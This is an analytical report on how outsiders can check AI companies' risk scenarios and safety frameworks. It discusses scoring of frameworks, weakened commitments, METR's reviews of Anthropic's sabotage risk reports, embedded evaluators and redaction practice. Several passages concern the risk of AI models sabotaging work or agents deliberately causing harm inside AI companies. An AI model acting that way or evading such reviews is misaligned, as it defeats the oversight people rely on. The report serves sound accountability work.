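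The scores cover only what companies have put in writing. A company may work carefully but publish little, or promise a lot and not deliver. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Companies also get credit for commitments regardless of their quality, so an outside audit counts even if the company picks a weak auditor. Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately demanding benchmark, which partly explains the low scores. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, and they publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others can dispute them.

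Readers could learn little about the scenario set even from a high score. A company could score 92% for identifying risks without any outsider having looked at its scenarios, because outside validation of risk models makes up a fifth of the score for risk modelling, which makes up two-fifths of the score for identifying risks.

### How the frameworks have changed

Some of the revisions weakened outside scrutiny. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a workstream for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the version they scored. Google DeepMind previously promised to update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models, but now says it may update them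 if it considers this necessary.

Anthropic released the third version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the scoring. The new version dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally, but Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. The company now issues regular risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board, can request an external review of them. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

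Meta's change is the most relevant to scenarios. Its earlier framework described a fully automated attack on a company with up-to-date software and excellent security, and one of its thresholds applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. In Version 2, the first cyber scenario describes an attack on an organisation with typical security, and Meta requires safeguards if the model would "substantially contribute" to it. A hospital with an unpatched server fell outside the old scenario but comes much closer to the new one. Meta builds its scenarios with its own staff and, "where appropriate", external experts. These experts may well improve the list, but they are not independent testers of it because they helped to write it.

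Under the Code of Practice, the European Commission now requires signatories to include a changelog with every framework update, describing how and why the framework changed. Updates to the scenario set need a changelog too.

### Reviews that went beyond procedure

The Finnish regulator's review of the planned repository at Olkiluoto is one of the few cases where an outside body with real authority has questioned whether a set of scenarios was comprehensive. Tosoni and colleagues interpret the regulator's criticism to mean that the scenarios may not have covered all the ways the important factors can develop and affect one another. On that reading, the criticism concerned combinations of factors, which analysts can go back and examine, as well as the list of factors.

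The remark also shows the problem with having no agreed standard. The analysts learned that their approach might be "partly lacking" in comprehensiveness, but not how many more scenarios would be enough or whether the gap could change the verdict on safety. A reviewer using the table above would have to name the missing combination and estimate its effect on the total.

The nuclear power industry has longer experience with outside review. In the United States, engineers who did not work on a plant's risk assessment compare it with a published standard, one requirement at a time, and record findings that the plant's analysts have to resolve. The standard covers technical content, such as which initiating events the analysts considered, so the reviewers check more than paperwork. The review still depends on whether the standard includes the right requirements.

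Reviewers can also challenge a whole study without having better estimates of their own. In 1978, a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

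In AI, the closest equivalents are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) saw drafts of a report on sabotage by AI models, with and without redactions, and asked for further evidence where the argument seemed to need it. According to METR, this evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, so METR could see what that team had already criticised.

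METR (2026) judged the information and the reasoning separately when it reviewed a later sabotage report, from March 2026. It found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that the reasoning was too weak in several places. Reviewers of scenario sets could usefully do the same, because a provider may describe a scenario fully and honestly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

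In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. This finding does not imply that the risk is high. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of one risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. If a provider reaches the right conclusion through flawed reasoning, its next report will probably repeat that reasoning when the model is more dangerous.

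METR also published an updated version of the May review, with an appendix on how the two versions differ. This is good practice because companies and reviewers often revise their documents together. In 2025, Anthropic's report and METR's review each went through several drafts. The exchange probably improved the report, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell how many problems the company would have missed by itself. For a scenario set, the reviewer should keep the result for the first version the provider submitted. If an outsider had to supply the scanner route, reporting only that the final set includes it would be misleading.

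In these reviews, METR examined an argument the company had written. METR built more of the case itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than companies had given it in earlier evaluations. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models and asked what harm AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. This approach is closer to the independent search in the table. But it covers only agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company, so even a flawless report of this kind would not show whether a provider had overlooked the risk of an attack on hospitals.

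### What the Code requires of external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires a provider to have qualified, independent evaluators carry out model evaluations in addition to its own. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience in evaluating models and adequate information security. A provider is exempt if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. In the second case, it must consider the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

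This duty covers the model but not the scenario set. Outside evaluators may still expose a gap in the set by accident, if the model does something that no scenario describes.

Other parts of the Code let the provider decide whether to seek outside review of its scenarios. A provider must describe in its framework whether input from external actors, apart from these evaluations, influences its decisions to develop or release a model. It may answer that such input has no influence. The signatories also recognise the importance of involving experts and members of the public in understanding a model's effects, but they do so in the recitals, which explain the Code's aims.

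The AI Office could do the review itself, since it receives the providers' frameworks and reports. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code doubted that the Office had enough staff and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also recommended a separate foresight unit, because nobody at the Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development. That unit would be well placed to run an independent search, because it could use the same hidden scenarios for every provider and compare the results.

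### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, OpenAI promised something similar, and six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

Anthropic carried out its part in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, but it can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

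METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. UA.News describes a middle level, where evaluators see less but can also publish freely, and a lower level for narrow reviews, where they need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lower level. Specialists in biology may be the people most likely to notice a missing biological scenario, so this arrangement lets Anthropic block publication of one of the findings the public most needs.

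Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Firms like his sell security services and may benefit from demand for more reviewers, but a simple calculation supports his point. If a provider has 300 scenarios and one person needs three days to trace the evidence for each, six people need 150 working days to cover them all.

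The six could trace 30 randomly chosen scenarios in 15 working days. If they found no serious errors, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 10% of the whole set contained any. They would have to draw the sample themselves, since a provider would probably choose its best work. The result would not apply to scenarios missing from the list.

A company can also withdraw voluntary access whenever it wants. Legislation like Illinois's audit law can make audits mandatory, but what the auditor learns about the scenarios depends on what the law requires. An auditor who has to certify only that a company followed its framework would approve the hospital set even though it lacks the scanner route. Legislators could avoid this by requiring auditors to report on each of the six claims, including those they couldn't test.

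### Independence and access

Reviewers depend on the companies they review for more than payment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Losing that access could harm an evaluator more than losing a fee. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing the reviewers itself, for a fixed term that the company can't cut short after an unwelcome finding.

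Reviewers can also have no financial ties to a company and still think like its risk assessors. If they share an office with the assessors, they will hear every day why the company excluded certain scenarios, and may come to find those reasons obvious.

No single team is therefore suited to checking all six claims. People with employee-level access are well placed to compare the boundary with actual use, trace the probabilities and find out who really makes the decisions. But their access includes the provider's list of scenarios, which is a drawback for the independent search. That search needs outsiders who know the setting where the system is used. In the hospital example, these might be a scanner technician, an ambulance dispatcher and someone who has investigated ransomware attacks. They need to know what the agent can do but shouldn't see the provider's list until they have submitted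 their own.

### Reviewing scenarios too dangerous to publish

Withholding scenarios that would help an attacker is reasonable, but it can also hide poor work. Readers of the redacted report can't tell whether it has, so they have to rely on someone who has also seen the full version. In 2025, METR reviewed both versions of Anthropic's first sabotage report and judged the redactions justified on balance.

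The arrangement works less well when redactions remove the evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers could therefore see only part of the case for those conclusions. Under the October agreement, METR can at least describe what kind of information is missing and say whether it agrees with the removal.

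Reviewers can usually publish a scenario's result without the steps that lead to it. If the maintenance firm had not yet closed its connection, they might divide the details of the scanner route into published and withheld parts like this.

| Published | Only for reviewers with clearance |
|---|---|
| An independent team found a scenario that ends in an outage of more than 72 hours | The steps of the attack |
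| Control of suppliers' connections would not have stopped it | The name of the firm and how its shared login works |
| It raises the highest estimate from 0.6% to 1.1% a year, above the tolerance of 1% | The evidence for the probability of each step |
| The set fails, and the provider has until a stated date to respond | The repairs, until they are in place |

The independent search is itself risky because it asks people to invent severe attacks that the provider may not have considered. For biological weapons, the reviewers' notes could be more dangerous than the provider's list. The reviewers can stop developing an attack once they have enough detail to tell which safeguards it would get past. One specialist with clearance can then compare the two lists, so that neither team has to read the other's. Because this relies heavily on one person's matching, a second specialist should repeat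 at least a sample of it.

Secrecy also makes it easier to rewrite a scenario after an incident. To prevent this, the provider can publish a digital fingerprint of the scenario file, but not the file itself, on the day it adopts the set. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters a single letter. A reviewer who sees the file two years later can confirm that it is the original.

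The public can accept secrecy about the steps of an attack more easily than secrecy about the result of a test. If a provider can't let reviewers publish whether a claim held, outsiders should treat that claim as untested. A regulator with access to the file may know more and can restrict the model on that basis, and the AI Act already obliges the AI Office to keep such information confidential. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on the provider's assurances has only the published result.
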